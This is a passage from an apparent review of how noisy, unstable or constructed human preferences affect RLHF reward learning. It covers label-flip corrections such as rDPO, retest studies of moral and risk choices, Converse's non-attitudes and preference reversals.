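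Slips are especially damaging to a learner that assumes added error. With β = 1 and a utility difference of 10, the logistic formula gives the worse option a chance of about 1 in 22,000. If an annotator presses the wrong button on such a pair once in a hundred times, the learner can fit that rate only by estimating the difference at less than half its true size.

### Tests with gambles

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran an early test in 1951, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe. Participants repeatedly accepted or declined bets. If someone accepted a bet about half the time, Mosteller and Nogee assumed that person was indifferent between accepting and declining it. They used such bets to estimate the person's utility for different amounts of money, and could then check the estimates against the remaining bets. Participants did not always choose the option with higher estimated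 utility, but they chose it more often as the difference grew. John Dashiell had found the same pattern in choices between colours in 1937.

These results rule out slips as the only source of inconsistency, because slips would be just as common for large differences as for small ones. The results are consistent with both added error and fluctuating tastes, since someone whose caution varies from day to day will also accept a bet more often as the prize rises.

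In 1994 the economists John Hey and Chris Orme gave 80 people 100 choices between two gambles, on two occasions. They fitted expected utility theory and several rival theories to each person's answers, adding a random error to each theory. For many participants the rivals fitted little better than expected utility, and they concluded that "expected utility plus noise" described behaviour reasonably well. They suggested that economists should spend more time studying the noise.

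Later work supported that advice. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that David Buschena and David Zilberman compared the same theories on one data set in 2000. The rival theories outperformed expected utility when Buschena and Zilberman assumed that errors were equally large in every choice, but none did when they let the size of the errors vary. The conclusion about what people wanted therefore depended on an assumption about their errors, and no one can test that assumption from choices alone.

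### How the logit model can misorder people

In 2018 the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed that a standard error model can even get the order of people wrong. Economists call the logistic formula "logit", and they often combine it with a utility function for money in which a number r stands for risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r)

Suppose two people can take $4 for certain or toss a coin for either $2 or $10. The first has r = 2 and values the coin toss at $3.33, while the second has r = 5 and values it at $2.38. Both should prefer the $4, and the more cautious person has more reason to. Yet with β = 20 for both, the logit model predicts that the first person takes the $4 73% of the time and the second 53%.

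This happens because the function squeezes the utilities of all amounts above $1 closer together as r rises. The difference between the $4 and the coin toss falls from 0.05 to about 0.007, while the errors stay the same size, so the cautious person's choices look almost random. A learner that works backwards from the 53% could arrive at either r = 5 or r = 1.4, because both fit equally well. If it estimates 1.4, it will rank the more cautious person as the less cautious one.

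Apesteguia and Ballester recommended letting r itself fluctuate. Anyone whose r is above about 1.35 at the moment of choice takes the $4. If each person's r varies around their usual value with a standard deviation of 1, the first person takes the $4 about 74% of the time and the second almost always, which is the right order. In choices other than gambles, too, the same amount of added error can hide one person's preferences more than another's just because of how the learner writes down their utilities.

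### Correcting for flipped labels

The corrections that developers apply to preference data mostly combine the Bradley–Terry model with slips. They assume that an annotator's true answer follows the logistic formula, and that something then reverses, or "flips", a share ε of the recorded labels. If the true chance of choosing x is p, the observed rate is

observed rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The first term counts the true choices of x that survive, and the second counts choices of y that became x by mistake. Solving for p gives

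p = (observed rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

An observed 70% with ε = 0.1 therefore means a true 75%. The same 70% means a true 83% if ε is 0.2, and 100% if ε is 0.3. Nobody observes ε, but the value a learner chooses for it determines whether the learner treats the same answers as a real division of opinion or as unanimity with many mistakes.

Most recent work applies the correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that does not use a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model to make chosen replies more probable relative to rejected ones. The size of that change serves as the difference in utility in the Bradley–Terry formula.

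Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, gave an early version with a mathematical guarantee. Training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model contradicts a label. Let L be the loss for the recorded label and L′ the loss for its reverse. Their method, called rDPO, replaces L with

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over random flips, equals the loss that the correct label would have given. The correction removes the bias but makes each label less informative, so the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, where ε is the probability that a label is flipped. This is 1.6 times as much data when 10% of labels are flipped and 25 times as much at 40%.

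Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on film reviews, where the goal was a positive tone and another model supplied the true score. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 out of 1, and rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on correct labels. The test favoured rDPO because they gave it the flip rate and kept only pairs in which one review was clearly more positive, so they had added almost all the noise themselves.

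In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a method that requires the developer to set only an upper limit on ε, rather than know its exact value. The method still works if the real rate is below that limit. With 40% of labels flipped in a summarisation dataset, replies chosen by their reward model beat the starting model's in 77.5% of comparisons, against 69.1% for an ordinary reward model and 68.6% for one with the rDPO correction.

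This tolerance comes from assuming that one reply in every pair is certainly better, so p is always 1 and every dissenting label is an error. If annotators are instead truly divided 60 to 40 and the developer sets the limit at 0.4, the correction formula returns (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 1, and the model learns that everyone agrees. For Ruth's and Karim's four answers, a limit of 0.25 is enough to erase the one vote for A. Wang and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs in real datasets are noisy, but any such estimate requires deciding which answers are wrong.

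### Judging each label separately

A single flip rate treats every label as equally suspect. Newer methods try to identify the suspect labels by comparing each one with how the model being trained ranks the replies. ROPO (Liang et al., 2025) reduces the weight of labels that conflict with the model's ranking, or drops them. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each label's weight among three possibilities: the label is correct, it is flipped, or the replies are too close to call. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, or RW-DPO (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), leaves most labels at full weight and reduces the weight only of those that clearly conflict with the model's ranking.

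Luo and colleagues compared several methods on about 20,000 pairs with randomly flipped labels. A separate reward model judged replies to 2,000 prompts. The table shows how often each method's replies beat those of DPO trained on the original labels, so 50% means equally good.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
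| rDPO, given the true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The two newer methods perform just as well as more labels are flipped, which is a large practical gain, but not because they find the wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others, and at best half of its flags were right. PLC-DPO did no better than chance. When 20% of labels were flipped, 20% of its correction fell on flipped labels. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so part of their advantage may be that they keep the model from learning any label too confidently.

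Having only one label per pair also limits how well any method can detect flipped labels. Luo and colleagues proved that even a learner that knew the true utilities could not reliably detect a flip in a close choice. If flipped and correct labels were equally common and the difference in utility was 1, the best possible detector would be wrong 27% of the time, because a person with that preference picks the reply they value less 27% of the time even without a slip.

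*PORT* (2026) considers two kinds of noise, flips at a fixed rate and ambiguity in pairs that are hard to tell apart. Correcting for flips cannot resolve ambiguity, because if the true preference rate p is 50%, the observed rate is also 50% at any flip rate ε.

### When flips are not random

Randomly flipped labels pull every choice rate towards 50%, but the preferred reply stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. The learner therefore ranks the replies correctly but underestimates how strongly people prefer the better ones. Flips that depend on the content of the replies can change the ranking.

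Suppose annotators all want the more accurate reply, but some stop reading long replies before the end. As a result, 40% of labels are flipped when the longer reply is more accurate, and none are when the shorter one is. If the two cases are equally common, the overall flip rate is 20%. Correcting with ε = 0.2 raises the observed 60% for accurate long replies only to 67%. For accurate short replies it gives 133%, which is impossible and shows that the assumption of a single flip rate was false. A model trained on these labels would learn that people value brevity, although none of the annotators does.

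Luo and colleagues tested this kind of error in simulations where they knew the true weight of each feature. They measured the angle between the true and learned weights, which is zero when the learner has the relative importance of every feature right. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, ordinary DPO had an angle error of 0.591 and rDPO had 0.592. rDPO's fixed-rate correction made the learned preferences stronger but no more accurate. RW-DPO reduced the error to 0.566, still far from the 0.153 that correct labels would have allowed.

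Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the probability that each pair's label was flipped, using features such as the length of the replies and how predictable their wording is. They flipped up to 40% of the labels according to length and measured how often the trained model preferred the right reply in unaltered test pairs. With 40% flipped, ordinary DPO was right 51.9% of the time, while rDPO was right 47.7% of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing. Their own method was right 70.8% of the time, close to its 73.1% without added flips.

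That result shows that a learner can undo non-random errors when their cause is known. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of equation that their method fits, using features that the method includes. A developer with real annotators would have to guess the cause, and a wrong guess could remove a real preference. For example, if some annotators do like short replies, a method that attributes their choices to inattention will treat that preference as an error and remove it. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) avoids modelling the cause and reports that its method, GAPO, outperforms other robust methods on both random and length-based flips. But the paper also creates its own "shorter is better" labels and counts them as errors from the start.

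These methods handle real disagreement less well than artificially flipped labels. Cho and colleagues applied theirs to a dataset in which several people had judged each pair. The average weight on "too close to call" was 8.1% when the annotators were unanimous, 9.0% when they disagreed and 10.0% when most of them called it a tie. The weights rise in the right order, but the differences are too small to tell a disputed pair from an undisputed one. A label can also contradict the model's prediction either because the annotator has unusual taste or because they pressed the wrong button, and a method that favors the prediction over the label will discount both.

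## How often one person's answers change

Methods that correct preference data usually judge a suspicious label by comparing it with a model's prediction. Asking the same annotator again would be a more direct check, but according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the most widely used RLHF datasets rarely include repeated ratings of the same output by the same person, although the PRISM dataset has some. Most of the evidence on how often people change their answers therefore comes from research on moral choices, opinions and gambles.

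### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two studies in which people chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. There were up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. In the second study, participants saw five facts about each patient, such as the years of life a transplant would add and the time already spent on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the facts shuffled to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

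They measured response stability, the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible figure is 50%.

In the second study, nearly everyone agreed about three of the repeated pairs, and average stability on these was at least 99%. On the three controversial pairs, average stability was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. The first study had only one controversial pair, and stability on it was 89.7%. People therefore departed from their usual answer to these four pairs 10% to 14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10% to 18%. Individuals varied widely. On one controversial pair, 20 people chose the same patient every time, while four split their choices almost evenly. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on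 all six pairs.

Slips cannot be the main cause, because people almost never changed their answers to the easy pairs. The second study also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Careless reading is harder to exclude. Someone who reads only two of the five facts will usually still give their normal answer to an easy pair, because nearly all the facts favour the same patient, but their answer to a controversial pair may depend on which two they read. However, careless readers should answer quickly, and people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 seconds for the others.

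A more likely explanation is that people waver when a decision is close by their own standards. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact, then used those weights to score both patients. On controversial pairs, people with a larger gap between the two scores gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.54). This calculation is partly circular because the weights were estimated partly from the repeated pairs, and choosing each patient in a pair equally often brings their estimated scores closer together.

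Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat. They still found that answers were less stable on closer pairs. Of the 1,410 people who took part, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The sessions were about 45 hours apart, each patient was described by eight facts, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers changed least when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. People who took many facts into account changed their answers more often than people who relied on a few.

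In both studies, lay people made hypothetical decisions. Transplant doctors might be steadier because they have rules and experience, or they might hesitate more because the consequences are real. Both studies also excluded answers from sessions in which people failed attention checks, so these figures may overstate how consistent ordinary annotators are.

### What a stability figure means

Suppose Ruth chooses reply A 86% of the times she sees a pair, and each answer is independent of the last. If she answers twice, the chance that she chooses A both times is 0.86², or 74%, and the chance that she chooses B both times is 0.14², or 2%. Her two answers therefore differ 24% of the time. If s is the share of her usual answer, the general formula is

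chance that two answers differ = 2s(1 − s)

The kidney studies measure how often a person departs from their usual answer, while studies that ask each question twice measure how often the two answers differ. The same behaviour from Ruth counts as 14% instability on the first measure and 24% on the second.

How consistently she answers also limits how accurately anyone can predict her answers. A model that always predicts A is right 86% of the time, and no model can do better without information about something that varies between occasions, such as how tired she is.

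| Share of usual answer, and ceiling on prediction | How often two answers differ | Average stability that six answers would show |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 66% |
| 60% | 48% | 67% |
| 70% | 42% | 73% |
| 80% | 32% | 81% |
| 86% | 24% | 86% |
| 90% | 18% | 90% |
| 99% | 2% | 99% |

The last column shows that close calls look more settled than they are when a question is repeated only a few times. If Ruth tossed a coin each time, six tosses would usually split unevenly, and the more frequent reply would count as her usual answer. On average, she would appear 75% stable after two answers, 66% after six, 62% after ten and 59% after twenty. Keswani and colleagues had six to ten answers per person for each repeated pair, so people were probably somewhat less stable on the hardest pairs than the published figures suggest. Counting how often two answers differ avoids this bias.

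Group averages also need adjusting because some people change their answers more often than others. If half of a group never changed their answers and the other half were 72% stable, the group would average 86%, but only 20% of paired answers would differ, compared with 24% if everyone were 86% stable. Participants in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues varied by about this much, so roughly a fifth of their paired answers to a controversial pair would differ.

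### Changing an answer and changing a rule

Ruth might give two different answers because the choice was close and she wavered, or because she now weighs the facts differently. To study the second possibility, Keswani and colleagues introduced a measure called model stability. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then checked how often a person's models from two sessions made the same prediction for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The score corrects for agreement by chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs when chance would give 50%, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

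Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups.

| People | Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | More stable | More stable | Relied increasingly on the facts that mattered most to them |
| 49 | More stable | Less stable | The same, but began by using more facts |
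| 55 | Less stable | More stable | Kept using many facts, with little change |
| 153 | Less stable | Less stable | Changed the weights on the facts the most |

"Stable" here means steadier than the median participant. Dividing people at the median always puts about half on each side, so the size of the last group does not show that instability is common. The two mixed groups are small because the two measures were strongly correlated, at 0.65.

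Model stability can be low even when a person's rule has not changed. If Ruth's weights stayed fixed but she wavered on close calls, her 60 choices on Monday and her 60 on Wednesday would still produce different estimates. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a participant who applied one fixed rule without error. In their second study, models fitted to this participant's separate sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, because 60 choices are too few to reveal a rule exactly. The figure for real people was 79.6%, so more than half of the apparent change in their rules could come from the small amount of data. The remaining nine percentage points might reflect changing rules or only wavering, since the simulated participant never wavered.

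The same difficulty affects Boerstler and colleagues' comparison between people. Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, six points less than models of one person's separate sessions. The researchers found this gap surprisingly small, but they had fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions and the models of separate sessions to only one session each. With equal amounts of data, the gap would probably have been wider.

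Changes over time are better evidence that people's rules shift. If people were only wavering, their answers would differ as much between sessions two days apart as between sessions eight days apart. Keswani and colleagues found that models trained on different sessions diverged more as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the drift over these few days was small. In the group of 153, models trained on one session also made more errors on later questions, and this trend was clear in three of four tests.

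People in the two groups with more stable answers came to rely on fewer facts. They may have grown tired and simplified the task, or practice may have taught them what they cared about. Whether a learner should follow the earlier or the later answers depends on which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues concluded that choices alone cannot show which one is.

Unstable answers were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate small neural network on each person's choices and tested it on choices it had not seen. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because even the best possible model would predict inconsistent answers less accurately, and part probably arises because the networks also had to learn from those answers. When they trained one language model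 on everybody's choices, the difference was only 5 points, but this shared model made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups.

### Moral dilemmas over weeks and years

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, most of them British, to judge six acts that would each sacrifice one person to save five others. People rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated it again about a week later. They gave a different number 49% of the time, but moved from one side of the scale to the other only 14% of the time. Such reversals were rarest in the case of a surgeon who could kill a patient for the organs (8%), and most common in the case of a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one (20%).

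Reversals were spread across many participants. Although 46% never reversed a judgement, 49% did so on one or two of the six dilemmas, and very few did so on more.

The 14% figure counts pairs of answers, so it should be compared with about 20% for the controversial kidney choices. People were therefore somewhat steadier on the dilemmas, though the 14% leaves out another 11% of answers that moved onto or off the scale's neutral midpoint.

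A person might reverse a judgement because a good argument changed their mind, which would not be noise. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. Somebody persuaded by an argument should keep the new view, but people who had reversed once were more likely to reverse again, with odds about five times as high. People would behave this way if the dilemma were a close call for them each time. About 16% of participants said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, but these people accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. The 19% is a rough guide, because people cannot always say why they changed an answer.

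A week is short compared with the time an AI system might rely on someone's answers. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, gathered retests over longer periods from three groups who rated their agreement with general moral statements, for example about loyalty or harm. The correlations between first and second answers varied with the subject of the statements:

- After 37 days, they ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 among 123 students.
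- After 30 days, they ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 among 137 people.
- After two and a half years, they ranged from 0.68 to 0.73 among 127 people.

The correlations were not much lower after two and a half years than after a month, which suggests that moral views do not drift steadily. Reversals made up 13% to 20% of answers over the two and a half years, not much more than the 14% that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found over a week with different questions. The groups were small and included different people, but the comparison suggests that much of the inconsistency appears within days and does not accumulate.

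### Choices about risk

Economists and psychologists have retested attitudes to risk on a much larger scale. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. It averaged 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks and 0.60 for questions about how often they do risky things, but only 0.25 for choices such as gambles. Retest correlations fell as the interval between tests grew, and they fell more for the questions than for the choices.

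This is a problem for value learning, which often relies on single choices. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that people describing their own habits can draw on many remembered occasions, whereas each gamble is one occasion. Measures with several questions were considerably more reliable than those with one. But even a reliable answer to one question may not help much in predicting the answer to another. Across all pairs of measures, the average correlation was only 0.17, and poor reliability explained little of the disagreement between them.

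Reliability can also be low when most people consistently make the same choice. Suppose 100 people choose between two gambles twice. Ninety-five choose the first gamble both times, one chooses the second both times, and two switch in each direction. Then 96% of people repeat their choice, but the correlation between the two rounds is only 0.31 because there are so few lasting differences between people to detect. A reliability of 0.25 therefore does not mean that people repeat their choices 25% of the time. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that highly structured experiments may override people's individual tendencies, which could lower reliability by reducing the differences between people.

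Average answers can stay steady while individual answers change. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) measured the caution and patience of 2,266 people every day during part of the COVID-19 pandemic. Both changed from day to day and moved with hospital admissions, but averages over longer periods suggested stability. Some of this variation had an identifiable cause, so a model given the hospital figures might have predicted people's answers better than one that relied on their long-term averages.

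### Comparisons between AI replies

Direct evidence on the comparisons used in RLHF is scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries. One reply in each pair used personal information about the user and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same reply 68% of the time.

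People repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones. When they had first called a reply "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few answers, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six even if strong and weak preferences were equally stable, but it fits the finding that people are less consistent on close choices about who should get a kidney. The form also allowed ties, so some people who did not repeat a preference may have become indifferent instead of switching to the other reply.

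People's answers seem to change less when they judge their own general statements. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed participants in the PRISM study about 22 months after they wrote instructions for how an ideal AI model should behave. Of the 530 who answered, 92% agreed that their old instructions still represented their preferences. But they read the instructions before answering, and endorsing an old answer is easier than writing the same one again. People can also hold the same principle for years and apply it differently to two similar replies.

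Retest figures are sometimes used as a target for AI predictions, and this makes the target too low. Suppose people repeat their answer to a two-option question with probability a. If all questions are equally hard, the share of the usual answer, and so the ceiling on prediction, is

s = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

A retest figure of 68% gives a ceiling of 80%. If some questions are harder than others, the ceiling is lower than the formula gives, but never lower than the retest figure.

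In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs with a "much better" answer, because people repeated slight preferences so unreliably. The model predicted 72.8% of choices on these pairs, and people repeated 74% of their strong preferences. If ties are ignored, a retest figure of 74% puts the ceiling on the model's accuracy anywhere from 74% to 85%, so the model may still have much to learn even though it nearly matches the retest figure.

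In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 American adults about subjects such as politics, religion and family, then asked them again two weeks later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, which the researchers used as a benchmark for AI models that imitated particular people. A model given each person's two-hour interview and other survey answers predicted 72.8% of their first answers, and another model, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, predicted 75.2%. A predictor that always gave each person's usual answer could score above 79.5%, because departures from that answer in either round lower the retest figure, while only those in the first round lower the predictor's score.

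Researchers can make the same mistake when they compare different people. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their answers. Its own model reached 65.7%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But a model can predict the report that most experts would choose, and by the formula above its ceiling is between 71.4% and 83%. The lower figure applies only if, on every pair, the experts either all agree or split evenly. Otherwise, some of the model's errors are on pairs where most experts would agree.

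## Answers given without a settled preference

Retests show how often people depart from their usual answer, but not whether they have a settled preference behind it. Collecting more of Ruth's answers helps a learner work out what she wants only if she has a settled preference, and social scientists have argued since the 1960s that people often lack one.

### Guessing in political surveys

The political scientist Philip Converse made the best-known version of this argument in his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Washington Monthly's *Remembering Philip Converse* (2015) describes much of modern public opinion research as an extension of his work, mainly that essay. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides, in nearly equal numbers each way. Answers four years apart were about as strongly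 correlated as answers two years apart. If people had been steadily changing their minds, the correlation should have been weaker over the longer interval.

Converse suggested that no opinions had really changed. In the simplest version of his model, some people hold a fixed opinion and always report it, while the rest have no opinion and give random answers, called non-attitudes.

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question three times, and 40 of them hold fixed opinions while the other 60 guess each time. Between the first and second interviews, about 30 of the guessers switch sides and 30 repeat their answer by chance. Everyone who switched must be guessing, so their third answers should be unrelated to their second. The 70 who did not switch are the 40 with opinions and the other 30 guessers, so about 55 of them should give the same answer a third time. Converse found that predictions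 of this kind closely fitted the answers to one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, but fitted the other questions less well.

The close fit is weaker evidence of guessing than it seems. If all 100 people instead had an opinion but reported it only 82% of the time, the results would be the same. About 30 would switch between the first two interviews, and their third answers would be unrelated to their second. Of the other 70, 55 would give the same answer again in the third interview. Three interviews cannot distinguish between the two explanations if nobody's underlying opinion changes and each answer is independent of the last.

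Repeating a question more times can distinguish people who are guessing from people with a settled preference, because a guesser's answers eventually split about evenly. In the second kidney study, only a few people's answers split this way on one controversial pair. But participants could see facts about each patient, and people may guess more often about policies they have never considered.

Kiley (2021) compares two later accounts of changing survey answers. In the "settled dispositions" model, people depart from a baseline and then return to it, whereas in the "active updating" model their changes last. Converse found that answers correlated just as strongly over four years as over two, which counts against active updating but is equally consistent with settled dispositions and guessing.

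Changing the answer options gives better evidence of non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which the pattern of answers shifted dramatically once people could say "don't know". Without that option, people may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Annotation forms that require a choice may have the same effect.

### Choosing one bet and paying more for the other

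The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered a different problem: people's answers can contradict each other without being random. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), they asked 261 male undergraduates to choose between pairs of bets and later to price each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a better chance of winning, and the other a larger prize. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) describe a pair with a 97% chance of winning $4 and a 31% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Both bets are worth just under $4 on average. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal.

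Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to how people work out each answer. Someone naming a price starts with the amount they could win and adjusts it down for the bet's other features. Someone choosing between bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. Eye-tracking supports this explanation, because people look more at probabilities when they choose and more at amounts when they name a price.

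After one experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student about his responses to two bets. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and bet B a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400. He chose B all three times he saw the pair. He also priced each bet three times, putting A at 500, 650 and 550 points and B at 400 every time. A test-retest measure would score him as 100% stable, whether it used his choices or which bet he priced higher. But a learner would rank B first if trained only on his choices, and A first if trained only on his prices. More data of the same kind would make it more confident in its ranking without revealing the conflict.

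Reversals also occur among people with gambling experience. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of this research, Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever considerations seem relevant, and do not carry a complete ranking in their heads. He based this on the finding that equivalent ways of asking about the same options often produce different rankings, contrary to what theories of rational choice assume. In RLHF, the same annotators might therefore rank replies differently when scoring them than when choosing between them, even if each method gives stable results.

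### Prices from a social security number

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested how arbitrary a constructed value can be in *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and two bottles of wine. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay for each.

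Those digits acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later answers towards it, even though they have nothing to do with what a keyboard is worth. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Each student's offers were therefore generally in a sensible order, even though their overall level was arbitrary.

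In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found much weaker anchoring in similar experiments, so the gap between $16 and $56 is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. If the pattern holds at all, comparisons are safer than ratings for learning what people like, because an anchor that raises every rating doesn't change their order. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has used anchoring in an argument about whether choices can reveal preferences.

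### Answering from what comes to mind

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller offered a way to combine non-attitudes with constructed preferences. According to Washington Monthly, he called the book "essentially a synthesis and extension" of two of Converse's papers. Zaller argued that most people hold many considerations on an issue, some on each side, rather than one fixed opinion or none, and that they answer from the ones that come to mind. In a 1987 survey, interviewers asked people what they were thinking about as they answered. Many mentioned considerations on both sides, and these people's answers were less stable from one interview to the next.

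Suppose 60% of the considerations Ruth might think of favour reply A. If she goes with the first one that occurs to her, she picks A 60% of the time. If she thinks of three and follows the majority, she picks A 65% of the time, and with nine she picks it 73% of the time. Thinking for longer makes her answers more stable, although the set of considerations she draws from is the same.

Under this model, her changing answers are informative because how often she picks A depends on the balance of her considerations. But it also depends on anything that affects which considerations come to mind. If an earlier question had been about brevity, she might think mostly of brevity every time she saw the form, and giving her the form again would not remove that bias.

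An experiment with driving videos shows how hard this kind of bias is to recognise. For *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed some participants a video of a self-driving car that obeyed traffic laws and others a video of a car that drifted across lanes and crashed. A third group saw neither video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence, from 46 people in each group who had passed attention checks. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the good driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the third.

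The crash may have brought safety to mind. Dandekar and colleagues instead interpret the result as a change in what people believed about the car. A fast manoeuvre is a worse idea for a car that drives badly, so someone who wanted safety just as much as before could still answer differently after seeing the crash. A change in answers between contexts is therefore not enough to show that a preference was constructed.

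### A classification of annotators' answers

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF. They argue that developers should find out whether an answer reports a preference before deciding how to combine it with other people's answers. They sort answers into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Ratings of the same item vary widely, with no plausible reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
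| Constructed preference | The rating changes with wording or framing | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rating makes no sense for the item, or groups understand the question differently | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | Answers are consistent over time and across equivalent wordings | Use it for training |

They propose four tests of consistency:

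- **Temporal consistency:** does the annotator rate the same item similarly at different times?
- **Framing consistency:** does the annotator rate items similarly when they differ only in wording?
- **Order consistency:** does the annotator's preference stay the same when the replies appear in a different order?
- **Cross-item consistency:** does the annotator take a coherent position on different items that involve the same value?

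Ghafouri and colleagues treat failing the temporal test as a sign of a non-attitude and failing the framing test as a sign of a constructed preference. These links are too simple. Participants in the kidney study changed their answers most on close decisions, so they would fail the temporal test there even if they had a view. Someone who answers from whatever comes to mind could fail both tests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

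Two annotators can pass all four tests while understanding a word such as "helpful" differently, as long as each is consistent. Defining the word may not solve this, because a definition such as "assists the user" is also open to interpretation. To find such differences, researchers can interview annotators about how they understood the question, or use differential item functioning analysis, which looks for items that groups answer differently even when their members have similar overall scores. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad questions with separate ones about qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.

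Differences in interpretation can also distort a framing test. In one example, two questions presented as equivalent ask how "harmful" a prompt is and how "dangerous" it is. Many people would call an insult harmful but not dangerous, so an annotator with settled views could answer the two questions differently.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

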